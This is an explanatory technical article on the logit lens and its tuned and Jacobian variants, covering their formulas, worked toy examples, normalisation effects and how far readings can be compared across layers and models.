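# The logit lens and related projection methods: how far their readings can be compared across layers, models and tasks

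## What the logit lens does and what people read from it

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model part-way through its computation. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and convert the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which gives a ranking of words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

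The method needs no training and only a few lines of code, which partly explains its popularity. According to *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), researchers have used it and methods derived from it to trace how predictions develop across layers, to look for factual information in a model's internal states and to study intermediate reasoning. Whether a ranking of words can support these uses depends on how one interprets it, and on whether a ranking from layer 10 is the same kind of measurement as one from layer 30 or from a different model.

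### From text to a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, the list has 1,600 entries.

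These vectors then go through the layers, of which the largest GPT-2 has 48. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position in the text take in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own, works on each position separately. For the lens, the important point is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

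hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position at layer ℓ, and Fₗ is the update (the formula leaves out what attention brings in from other positions). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that at the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, one can read the next-token prediction directly from it.

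The output head does this reading off. It first applies the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. It then applies the unembedding matrix, Wᵤ, which holds one list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised state entry by entry with a token's weights and adding up the products gives that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

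The model produces such a distribution at every position of the input. To write longer text, a program picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### The formula and a small example

The logit lens applies the output head, unchanged, to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

reading at layer ℓ = softmax( Norm(hₗ) Wᵤ )

All later layers drop out of the calculation. Nothing else differs from what the model does at its output.

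A toy model with invented numbers has hidden states with two entries and a vocabulary of three words. Its prompt, "Miles Davis plays the", comes from *Week 1*, a page of Northeastern University's course on interpretability. At a middle layer, the state at the last position is (7, 1). The remaining layers add (−6, 6), so the final state is (1, 7). The model normalises each state by dividing it by its root mean square, which is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5 for both, so the normalised states are (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4). GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the entries, but the toy model skips this step because it would leave only the difference between a state's two entries.

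| Word | Weights in Wᵤ | Middle layer: logit | Middle layer: probability | Final layer: logit | Final layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jazz | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| horn | (1.5, 1) | 2.3 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| trumpet | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

For example, the middle-layer logit of "horn" is 1.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The lens therefore gives the ranking jazz, horn, trumpet, while the model's output ranking is trumpet, horn, jazz. The course page shows a similar sequence for its prompt, which moves from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet" across the layers.

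Work on lenses often uses two measures, KL divergence and perplexity. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in bits or nats. It is 0 for identical distributions, and the middle-layer reading in the table is 2.26 bits from the final prediction. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the text that follows. For a single token, it is one divided by the probability the distribution gives that token, and for a longer text it is the geometric mean of those values. If the next word is "trumpet", the middle-layer reading has a perplexity of about 19 and the final prediction has one of about 1.4.

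Studies that use the logit lens do not all compute the same thing. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, applies the same normalisation and output matrix that each model uses at its normal output. For its plots, the 2020 post normalised the state but left out the learned rescaling that follows. Northeastern gives a formula with no normalisation, perhaps as shorthand. In the toy model, leaving out the normalisation would keep the ranking the same but raise the probability of "jazz" at the middle layer from 59 to 92 per cent. In a real model, where the normalisation also shifts and reweights the entries, the ranking could change too. So two published lens probabilities may not be comparable even when they come from the same layer of the same model.

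Unlike older tools, the logit lens requires no training. Researchers usually search a hidden state for information by training a probe, a small classifier that detects a property they have chosen. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, point out that this requires a separate probe for each layer and a predefined set of labels, and that the results may reveal little about the task the model was trained for. The lens needs no labels and can return any token in the vocabulary, but nothing else. Two later variants, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, insert a correction for each layer before the output head.

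### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

In the post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and laid out the readings as a table. Each column was a position in the text and each row was a layer, with every other layer left out to save space. Each cell showed the top-ranked token, and its colour gave that token's logit. An outline marked the cells whose token matched the model's final top token.

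Many of the early readings were wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an", some layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the readings changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", they changed from "million" to a comma, which was the model's final output, and never reached the correct "billion". A lens reading can therefore converge on the model's output even when that output is wrong. nostalgebraist described a general movement from nonsense in the lower layers, through words of the right part of speech or register, to better guesses in the upper layers. Some of these phases were missing at some positions.

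The top token alone is a narrow summary of 50,257 scores, so the post also plotted the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. That token usually ranked near the top by the middle layers, even when another token ranked first. A third set of plots showed the KL divergence of each layer's reading from the final prediction, which fell fairly smoothly after the first layer.

But the readings jumped suddenly between the input and the first layer. They almost never looked like the input tokens, and nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model discards its input at once and works "in predictive space" from then on. Two readers objected in the comments that KL divergence is not a true distance (it changes when one swaps the two distributions), so a large jump measured from the output does not imply a large jump measured from the input. The added plots partly supported this objection,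 showing that the claim about discarded input had depended in part on how the jump was measured. Measured from the input, the jump was still there but far smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000.

Another experiment used a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the word reached the top of the readings only in the very last layers. The model copied the word, so the information must have been present somewhere earlier. A table of top tokens cannot show whether it was at the position of the first "plasma", where attention could retrieve it late, or at the later position in a form that the output head does not pick up.

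Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the output head will produce meaningful results from an intermediate state. One can imagine a model that rotates its vectors at every layer, makes exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 and yields gibberish under the lens. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. First, each layer adds to what it receives, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn. Second, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are plausible reasons to expect the lens to work often, but they do not establish how far it will work in any given model.

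All this came from plots of a few passages, and the original post used only one family of models. The method also extracts only some of the information in the hidden states, which is why nostalgebraist called it a "lens".

### GPT-Neo, CTRL and a lens that keeps the last layer

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including Salesforce's CTRL and GPT-Neo, a family that the open research group EleutherAI had modeled on GPT-3. In the notebook, nostalgebraist also examined the contributions of each layer's attention and perceptron parts separately.

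On GPT-Neo the plain lens failed to extract useful information. The notebook therefore offered a variant, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as follows, with F_L for the update of the last layer:

extended reading at layer ℓ = softmax( Norm( hₗ + F_L(hₗ) ) Wᵤ )

In one variant of the logit lens, the state skips every remaining layer except the last before entering the output head. In GPT-Neo, the last layer seems to do much of the conversion of the state into a form that the output head can use, so keeping it ought to help. According to nostalgebraist, it helped dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues call the variant only partially successful, and in their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it gives nothing interpretable before layer 21.

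The repair makes readings harder to compare. An extended reading includes the computation of an additional layer, and that layer receives a kind of input it was not given in training. A difference between a plain reading of GPT-2 and an extended reading of GPT-Neo may therefore reflect the methods as well as the models.

### Present, best guess, used

Before they built their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on the logit lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students. To find out whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, one student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student was reasonably unsure what general conclusion to draw, because at least three different claims could be based on this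 observation.

The most modest claim is that the hidden state at that layer contains some information about stewards. A stronger claim is that "steward" was the model's best guess so far, the word it would have produced had it stopped there. The strongest is that the model used the information later, so the output would have been different without "steward" in the middle layers. People easily move from a weaker claim to a stronger one. The 2020 post put "believes" in quotation marks when describing what GPT-2 holds after each layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the readings as the "evolution of belief" without a similar qualification, though it warns about noise in early layers.

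A clear reading is fair evidence that a word is present in the state, since the output head has found the word's direction without any training for the purpose. The evidence is best where the researcher knows the right answer beforehand, as in the tasks in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, where every correct intermediate value is a word in the vocabulary and its probability can be checked. In other tasks, there are rival explanations to rule out. For example, Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the middle layers often yield English words when a model translates from French to Chinese. Northeastern asks its students to consider whether the unembedding matrix might pull almost any vector towards English tokens, or whether tokenization produces the effect. A missing word proves little, as the "plasma" case suggests. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between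 scripts, uses only the last ten layers for its lens readings because earlier ones can be poorly calibrated.

The best-guess claim is counterfactual, because an ordinary model never has to commit to a token at a middle layer. Lincroft and colleagues explain the lens to beginners by asking what the model would choose if it had to commit at this layer, and they add that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Ordinary training also does not prepare the middle layers to be read this way. One can check how closely the readings agree with the final output over many texts, using KL divergence or perplexity, and whether they systematically favour certain words. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a bias rules out treating the readings as beliefs that change with new evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction.

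Neither kind of evidence shows that the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the state and observing the output. Ablation removes a direction or a component from the computation, while activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. The *PatchLens* paper applies the lens to the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Copying the same state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The patch shows that this state can carry the answer into another run, even though the lens ranked "France" above "Paris".

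How well information can be decoded from a model's state does not always match how much the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this with trained probes on image models that count objects. In the final layer, the probes recovered the count very well from the positions that show the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although the probes found little information about the count there. The experiment did not involve language models or the logit lens, but the same problem can affect lens readings because they also only decode information. *Beyond the Training Horizon* accordingly treats lens readings as evidence about what a state represents, and pairs them with interventions before making causal claims.

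Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. The claim about presence needs known intermediate answers, the one about the best guess needs agreement with the output, and the one about use needs interventions. The sections below cover these kinds of evidence, starting with the algebra, which determines part of what a reading can mean without any experiments.

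## What the algebra assumes, and two corrections

A little algebra shows what the logit lens leaves out when it skips the later layers. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the vector that finally enters the output head is the state at layer ℓ plus all the updates that come after it. If Sₗ stands for the sum of those updates, the model computes

final logits = Norm( hₗ + Sₗ ) Wᵤ, with Sₗ = Fₗ(hₗ) + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ₊₁) + … + F_L(h_L)

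The logit lens uses hₗ in place of hₗ + Sₗ, which amounts to setting Sₗ to zero, as Belrose and colleagues point out. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes this as approximating the remaining layers by the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

The formula for the final logits holds exactly for transformers that normalise a copy of the state before each layer and leave the running sum unchanged. Other transformers normalise the running sum after every layer, so their output is not a plain sum of updates. Belrose and colleagues say that both the logit lens and their own method suit mainly the first kind, which is far more common among leading models.

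Zero is a convenient value for Sₗ, but if the sum really were zero, the later layers would have no effect on the prediction.

### A missing constant and a missing rotation

Over many texts, one can split Sₗ into a constant vector bₗ, a part Bₗhₗ that depends linearly on the current state, and a remainder. Adding hₗ gives

hₗ + Sₗ = Aₗhₗ + bₗ + remainder, with Aₗ = I + Bₗ

where I is the identity matrix. The logit lens keeps hₗ and drops everything else.

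Suppose the output head scores the word "red" by the first entry of a two-entry state and "blue" by the second. The state at a middle layer is (3, 1), and on every text the later layers add (0, 4). The logit lens gives "red" 71 per cent, but the final state is (3, 5) and the model gives "blue" 62 per cent. The lens is wrong because it omits the constant (0, 4) that the later layers always add. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network may rely on the average of its later updates as a bias term. Without that term, the output head may receive a vector unlike any it received in training and return nonsense. Their first correction adds a learned constant to the state before the output head.

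A constant is no help if the layer stores its information along other directions than the ones the output head reads. In another toy model with the same two words, the later layers turn every state clockwise by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The middle-layer state is (−1, 3). The logit lens reads the entries as they stand and gives "blue" 86 per cent. The final state is (3, 1), and the model gives "red" 71 per cent. For this state the later updates add up to (4, −2), but for the opposite state, (1, −3), they add up to (−4, 2). If both states are equally common, the average update is zero and there is no constant to learn. The matrix

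A = [ 0 1 ; −1 0 ]

does repair the reading, because it turns (−1, 3) into (3, 1) before the output head sees it, and the lens then gives "red" 71 per cent as well.

The uncorrected readings are also misleading as a sequence. Halfway through the turn the state is about (1.4, 2.8), so the logit lens gives "red" 14 per cent at the first layer, 35 per cent at the halfway layer and 71 per cent at the end. The first state already determined the answer and only the coordinates changed, but the rising percentages make it look as if the model gradually switched to "red". Each layer also needs its own matrix, since a halfway state has only 45 degrees left to turn. Measurements in real models suggest that these changes in representation are gradual and widespread.

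The remainder is harder to correct because it contains whatever the later layers compute non-linearly and whatever attention brings in from other positions. No matrix applied to hₗ can recover information that hₗ does not yet contain, although it can sometimes predict that information from what is already there.

### Why probabilities from two layers are not on one scale

Even without any missing constant or rotation, two lens probabilities may not be comparable, because of the normalisation. Many recent models use root-mean-square normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

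Norm(z) = Γz / r(z)

where Γ holds one learned weight per entry and r(z) is the root mean square of all the entries of z. The important part is r(z), a single positive number that depends on the whole state, including entries that have nothing to do with the words of interest.

Suppose a state has three entries, the vocabulary has two words, and the words' logits are the first two entries divided by the root mean square of all three, with no learned weights. For the state (3, 1, 0), the root mean square is √(10/3) ≈ 1.83. The logits are 3/1.83 = 1.64 and 1/1.83 = 0.55, and softmax gives the first word 75 per cent. Changing the third entry to 10 leaves the first two entries the same but raises the root mean square to √(110/3) ≈ 6.06. The logits shrink to 0.50 and 0.17, and the first word's probability falls to 58 per cent.

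| State | Root mean square | Difference before dividing | Logit difference | Probability of first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.83 | 2 | 1.10 | 75% |
| (3, 1, 10) | 6.06 | 2 | 0.33 | 58% |
| (30, 10, 0) | 18.26 | 20 | 1.10 | 75% |

If the middle row came from layer 10 and the top row from layer 30, the model would seem to have become more confident, even though the only change was that a large entry disappeared. KL divergence has the same problem, since the middle reading is 0.09 bits from the top one although the preference did not change. The case is plausible because, as Belrose and colleagues note, hidden states often contain a few dimensions with very high variance, unevenly distributed across layers.

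Readings can also be reported in other ways, such as ranks, but each omits some information. Under root-mean-square normalisation, r(z) does not affect ranks, because dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change their order. But ranks omit the margin, so a word that barely leads looks the same as one with nearly all the probability. Ranks are also less reliable in GPT-2, whose normalisation adds a learned constant after dividing. That constant adds a different fixed amount to each word's logit, and when the rest of the logit shrinks, these amounts can reorder the words.

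A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of two chosen words' probabilities, and it does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. But the researcher has to choose the pair beforehand, both words may rank low, and the difference still shrinks as r(z) grows, as the table shows. Comparing the raw values, without dividing by r(z), makes the first two rows equal. The third row then appears to hold ten times the preference of the first, even though the output head treats the two identically. Since hidden states differ in length from layer to layer, raw values mostly replace one scale problem with another.

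A probability at least shows how a word compares with the whole vocabulary at one layer. But it depends on r(z) and on every other word's logit, so it can fall because another word's logit rose. Ranks are usually the safest of the three for comparing layers, preferably reported with the logit difference so that readers can see when a lead is narrow.

### Crediting single components

The same sum yields another common tool. If one starts it at the bottom of the model, the final state is the token's embedding plus the updates of all layers, and each update is in turn the sum of what attention and the perceptron add. For a given text, the final root mean square r is a known number. With that number held fixed, the logit of a word splits exactly into

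logit = ( w · embedding + w · first update + … + w · last update ) / r

where w is the word's list of output weights, multiplied by the learned weights of the normalisation, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Direct logit attribution credits each component with its own term in this sum.

In the Miles Davis example from the previous section, the middle-layer state was (7, 1), the remaining layers added (−6, 6), and r was 5. "Trumpet" had the weights (0, 2), so the early layers contribute 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 to its logit and the later layers contribute 2 × 6/5 = 2.4, for a total of 2.8. "Jazz" had the weights (2, 0), so the early layers contribute 2.8 and the later layers −2.4, for a total of 0.4.

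A logit lens reading is the running total of these contributions up to one layer, except that the lens divides by the size of that layer's state, while attribution divides by the size of the final state. Both sizes were 5 in the example. Attribution therefore puts all layers of one text on a common scale. However, it counts only what a component writes directly into the output, so it misses what that component causes later ones to write.

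### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues combine the missing constant and the missing change of basis in a single affine map for each layer, which they call a translator:

tuned reading at layer ℓ = softmax( Norm( Aₗhₗ + bₗ ) Wᵤ )

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ are the only things they train. The model and its output head stay as they are. Every translator starts as the identity, with Aₗ = I and bₗ = 0, so before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. Training then minimises the average KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final distribution on the same text:

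loss = average over texts of KL( final distribution ‖ tuned reading )

Barez and colleagues print the formulas for the logit lens and the tuned lens without the final normalisation, which affects what the translator can do. With normalisation, multiplying both Aₗ and bₗ by 10 changes nothing, but shrinking a single entry changes the size of the whole state and so rescales the other entries. For example, a translator could delete the third entry of (3, 1, 10) and raise the first word's probability from 58 back to 75 per cent. Because the loss compares whole distributions, training rewards such adjustments wherever they bring the lens closer to the output on average. A tuned-lens probability is therefore better grounded than a logit-lens one, but only as an estimate of the final probability.

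The translator is trained to match the model's own distribution, not to predict the word that comes next in the text. According to Belrose and colleagues, this removes the incentive for it to learn things the model has not learned, a known risk with probes trained on correct labels. The translator can still learn shortcuts. If some feature of an early state correlates with a certain answer, using that feature lowers the loss, whether or not the model has begun to compute the answer.

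The maps are fairly small. If the hidden state has d entries, Aₗ has d × d entries. The largest GPT-2 has a hidden state of 1,600 entries, so each layer's map has about 2.6 million, whereas separate unembedding matrices would need about 80 million each. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding also took considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave a worse perplexity.

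Belrose and colleagues trained their translators for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. They used part of the models' validation data where it was available and a separate part for evaluation. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. Din and colleagues proposed a method at about the same time, in 2023, that Belrose and colleagues call relatively similar.

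The matrix and the constant contribute different shares of the correction at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the matrix did almost nothing in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing the learned constant brought the KL divergence between the tuned and the plain readings nearly to zero. The paper concludes that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. More exactly, its improvement over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input, because it comes from adding the same vector whatever the text. A better score at these depths may mean only that the translator has learned which words are common.

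### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also puts a matrix in front of the output head. They calculate this matrix from the model's derivatives rather than training it.

A small change to the state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final state at that position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t records these effects: each of its numbers gives the change in one entry of the final state at position t′ per unit of a very small change in one entry of the earlier state. The lens averages it:

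Jₗ = average over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

Jacobian reading at layer ℓ = softmax( Norm( Jₗhₗ ) Wᵤ )

The Jacobian is averaged across texts because, in a single text, it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way the model uses the concept in that text. The average is supposed to keep only the general tendency. But if a feature raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not show it.

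To calculate Jₗ, a program runs the model on a text and stores the states. It then uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives in training, to work backwards from one entry of the target state. One backward pass gives that entry's derivatives for every layer and position. The program repeats this for each entry and averages over positions and texts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens (128,000 tokens in total), a tiny fraction of what the tuned lens uses. But each text requires as many backward passes as the state has entries, usually thousands. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned and published, says a version with only ten texts would be feasible even for the largest models. The resulting Jₗ applies to only one saved version of one model, as *U-Space* notes, but it does not depend on the task being studied.

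The formula averages over target positions, while the paper's pseudocode sums over them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which adapts the lens to a different architecture, also uses the sum. For sequences of equal length, this makes no practical difference if the average gives every pair of positions the same weight. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, so the sum is 64.5 times larger, and the normalisation removes any constant factor. Averaging first over the later positions separately for each starting position would make a difference, because that gives more weight to pairs near the end of the text.

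The choice of target layer matters more. The main formula uses the final layer, but the default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the penultimate one, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer mostly fine-tunes next-token predictions. The output head then receives an estimate of a state that has not been through the last layer, so the logit lens's assumption still applies to that layer. This is probably harmless where the last layer changes little, but the default could be a poor choice for a model like GPT-Neo, where the last layer seems to do much of the conversion.

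Setting Jₗ = I turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, used this to test its code and got readings identical to the logit lens's to the last digit.

The Jacobian lens can correct a change of basis but not a constant offset, because it has no constant term. When the later layers always add (0, 4), the final state changes exactly as much as the middle one does, so the Jacobian is the identity. The lens still gives "red" at 71 per cent, although the model outputs "blue". In the rotated-layer example, the Jacobian is the rotation matrix A, and the lens recovers "red" without any training.

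Multiplying a Jacobian by a state does not generally give the model's output, even for a single text. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18, but f(3) is 9. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed ordinary Jacobians from the input to the predicted output vector for several open models and found that multiplying them by the input did not reproduce that vector. An altered Jacobian, which treats parts of the normalisation, the attention and the activation functions as fixed numbers, reproduced it with a relative error of about one in a million. This is much like writing x² at 3 as "3 times x". The altered Jacobian holds only for the exact input used to compute it, so it cannot replace an average over many texts.

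The lens makes another approximation by averaging effects on the final state before applying the normalisation. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to analyse records of AI agents at work, points out that the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context. Jₗ therefore measures an average effect on the final state, which is not the same as an average effect on the logits.

Pairs of positions also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved one of a few positions that influenced, or responded to, many positions. A reading therefore mainly reflects these strong connections,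 even though the formula counts every pair equally.

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues had already used Jacobians to approximate parts of a language model. They derived a separate linear map for each kind of relation. The map for "plays the instrument", for example, takes the model's representation of "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The Jacobian lens applies the same kind of approximation to everything the model might output, with one map per layer.

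### Predicting the output or measuring an effect on it

The two corrections have similar formulas and agree for the rotated layer, but they use their matrices for different purposes. The tuned lens predicts the final output from the state in whatever way works, while the Jacobian lens measures how changing the state would, on average, change the final states.

A predictive lens and a Jacobian give different results when two features in the model tend to occur together. Suppose the later score for "basketball" is the strength of a feature at this position plus twice the strength of a feature at an earlier position, and that the two strengths are always equal in the training texts. The best prediction of the score from this position's feature alone is 3 times its strength, so a predictive lens learns 3. A Jacobian gives 1, because increasing that feature by 1 while leaving the earlier position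 unchanged raises the score by only 1. The 3 is better for predicting the likely answer, while the 1 is better for measuring how much this state contributes to it.

Yan and colleagues show when the two kinds of number coincide. The best linear prediction of a later state y from a hidden state h, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

and the constant E[y] − W*E[h], where Cov stands for covariance and E for an average. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions) and y is a smooth function of h, the average Jacobian is exactly W*. Outside the Gaussian case a gap can open between them, and even the best linear map misses any curvature in the later layers. In Qwen3-8B both errors shrank as the layer being read came closer to the target. This fits the general experience that the Jacobian lens is noisy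 in early layers, though the paper calls itself work in progress. Its formula for the total error also adds a squared error in the output to the squared size of a matrix, which is correct only if the entries of the hidden state are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.

The theorem does not make the two lenses equivalent. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence for the next token, not squared error for present and future states. The proof also assumes the later state depends on a single hidden state, but in a transformer it also depends on the states at other positions. In the basketball example, the best predictive slope would be 3 and the derivative 1 even if both features were Gaussian.

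*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains the advantage of Jacobians in a similar way. It argues that regression picks up concepts that merely tend to follow from the current one, while a very small change leaves the model no room for further processing, so the Jacobian reflects only what the state contains. The point about regression is convincing, but the claim about the Jacobian goes too far, because a Jacobian includes the later layers' response to a small change. If those layers turned "France" into "Paris" by a fixed linear rule, that rule would be part of Jₗ, and the lens could show "Paris" at a layer that held only "France". The Jacobian leaves out processing that sets in only when the change is large.

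*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, shows how different the results of the Jacobian lens and the logit lens can look. Its author gave a small 34-layer Gemma model from Google the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 22 to 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first, although the word would be a strange continuation. The logit lens at first gave ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

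Barez and colleagues write that the Jacobian lens aims to show what the model is computing internally, not just what it is going to predict. The formula only gives a list of words that the state would, on average and for small changes, make the model more likely to say now or later. Experiments are needed to test whether these words are also steps in the computation. But the difference in aims already affects how the lenses should be judged. The tuned lens is meant to agree closely with the model's final prediction, whereas a Jacobian lens that disagrees with that prediction may be working as intended.

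## Comparing layers: agreement with the output and changes of representation

Researchers can score each layer's reading against the model's final prediction and plot the scores by layer. The curve is hard to interpret because a bend at layer 20, for example, has two possible explanations: the model may have computed something new there, or its hidden states may have changed to a format that the lens decodes better. Measurements within a single model can partly separate these explanations.

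### Bias and perplexity by layer

The tuned lens paper dates from 2023, which is old for this field, but later studies still use its measures and its trained lenses. Belrose and colleagues defined the bias of a lens by averaging over many texts. For every token in the vocabulary, they took the average probability that the model finally gives it and the average probability that the lens gives it at one layer. The bias is the divergence between the two averages:

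bias at layer ℓ = KL( average final distribution ‖ average reading at layer ℓ )

In GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and it kept favouring some tokens over others until the end of the network. Belrose and colleagues computed the same divergence between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 12 billion, and found a difference of 0.0068 bits. Reading GPT-Neo at a middle layer therefore changed which words were predicted on average several hundred times as much as the 75-fold difference in size between the Pythia models did. GPT-Neo is a hard case for the logit lens, though, so other models may show much less bias. The tuned lens had significantly less bias on GPT-Neo.

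Low bias is a weak requirement, because bias measures whether a lens gives certain words too much or too little probability on average, not whether its readings depend on the text. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and reads four texts. On each text it gives "the" 40 per cent and one of the other words, a different one each time, 60 per cent. On average, "the" gets 40 per cent and each other word gets 15. A lens that returned these averages for every text would have zero bias. But it would rank "the" first every time, although the model never does, and each reading would be 1.2 bits from the final distribution.

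Perplexity is stricter because it scores each reading against the word that actually came next. Belrose and colleagues computed it on 16.4 million tokens per model. In the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity tended to fall from one layer to the next. On BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model, they ran both lenses with and without the model's last layer. The tuned lens did better both times, so its correction does more than replace that layer. However, the comparison somewhat favours the tuned lens, because it was trained to match the model's own predictions and the logit lens had no such training. Scoring on separate text rules out memorised answers but does not remove this advantage.

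### How the hidden states drift

A better perplexity does not reveal whether a translator mainly supplies a missing constant or mainly changes the basis. To look at the basis directly, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of entries in the state varies together across many tokens. For the matrices C and D of two layers, they computed

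similarity = ⟨C, D⟩ / ( ‖C‖ ‖D‖ )

Here ⟨C, D⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, and ‖C‖ is the square root of ⟨C, C⟩. The result is 1 if the two matrices differ only in scale.

At layer 4 of Pythia 12B, two entries with very high variance appear in the state. They dominate the comparison and can hide changes in the other entries. Suppose three entries vary independently, with variances of 1, 3 and 100 at one layer and 3, 1 and 100 at another. The similarity is 0.9996, although the first two entries have swapped variances. Without the third entry, it is 0.6. When Belrose and colleagues removed the two outlier entries from Pythia's covariance matrices, they found that similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance at the final layer often differed sharply from that of the layer just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens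 because the output head is trained on states in the final layer's format.

The covariance can also change because a layer adds new information, even if it leaves the old information exactly as it was. A more direct test is to use one layer's translator on another layer's states and see how much worse it gets:

penalty from layer ℓ to layer m = loss of ℓ's translator at m − loss of ℓ's translator at ℓ

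The penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers. Pairs of layers with more similar covariances had lower penalties, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). This fits the idea that translators correct for drift but doesn't prove it, because similarity and penalty both also depend on how far apart the layers are.

Belrose and colleagues found higher penalties when they applied a translator from a layer with the outlier entries to a layer without them than when they did the reverse. The outliers may well be the reason, since a translator that relies on them lacks the input it needs when they are absent. But the layers without outliers are also the earliest ones, which contain the least information about the answer, so a translator moved back to one of them would do worse even if the format never changed. The penalty therefore reflects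 differences in both format and content.

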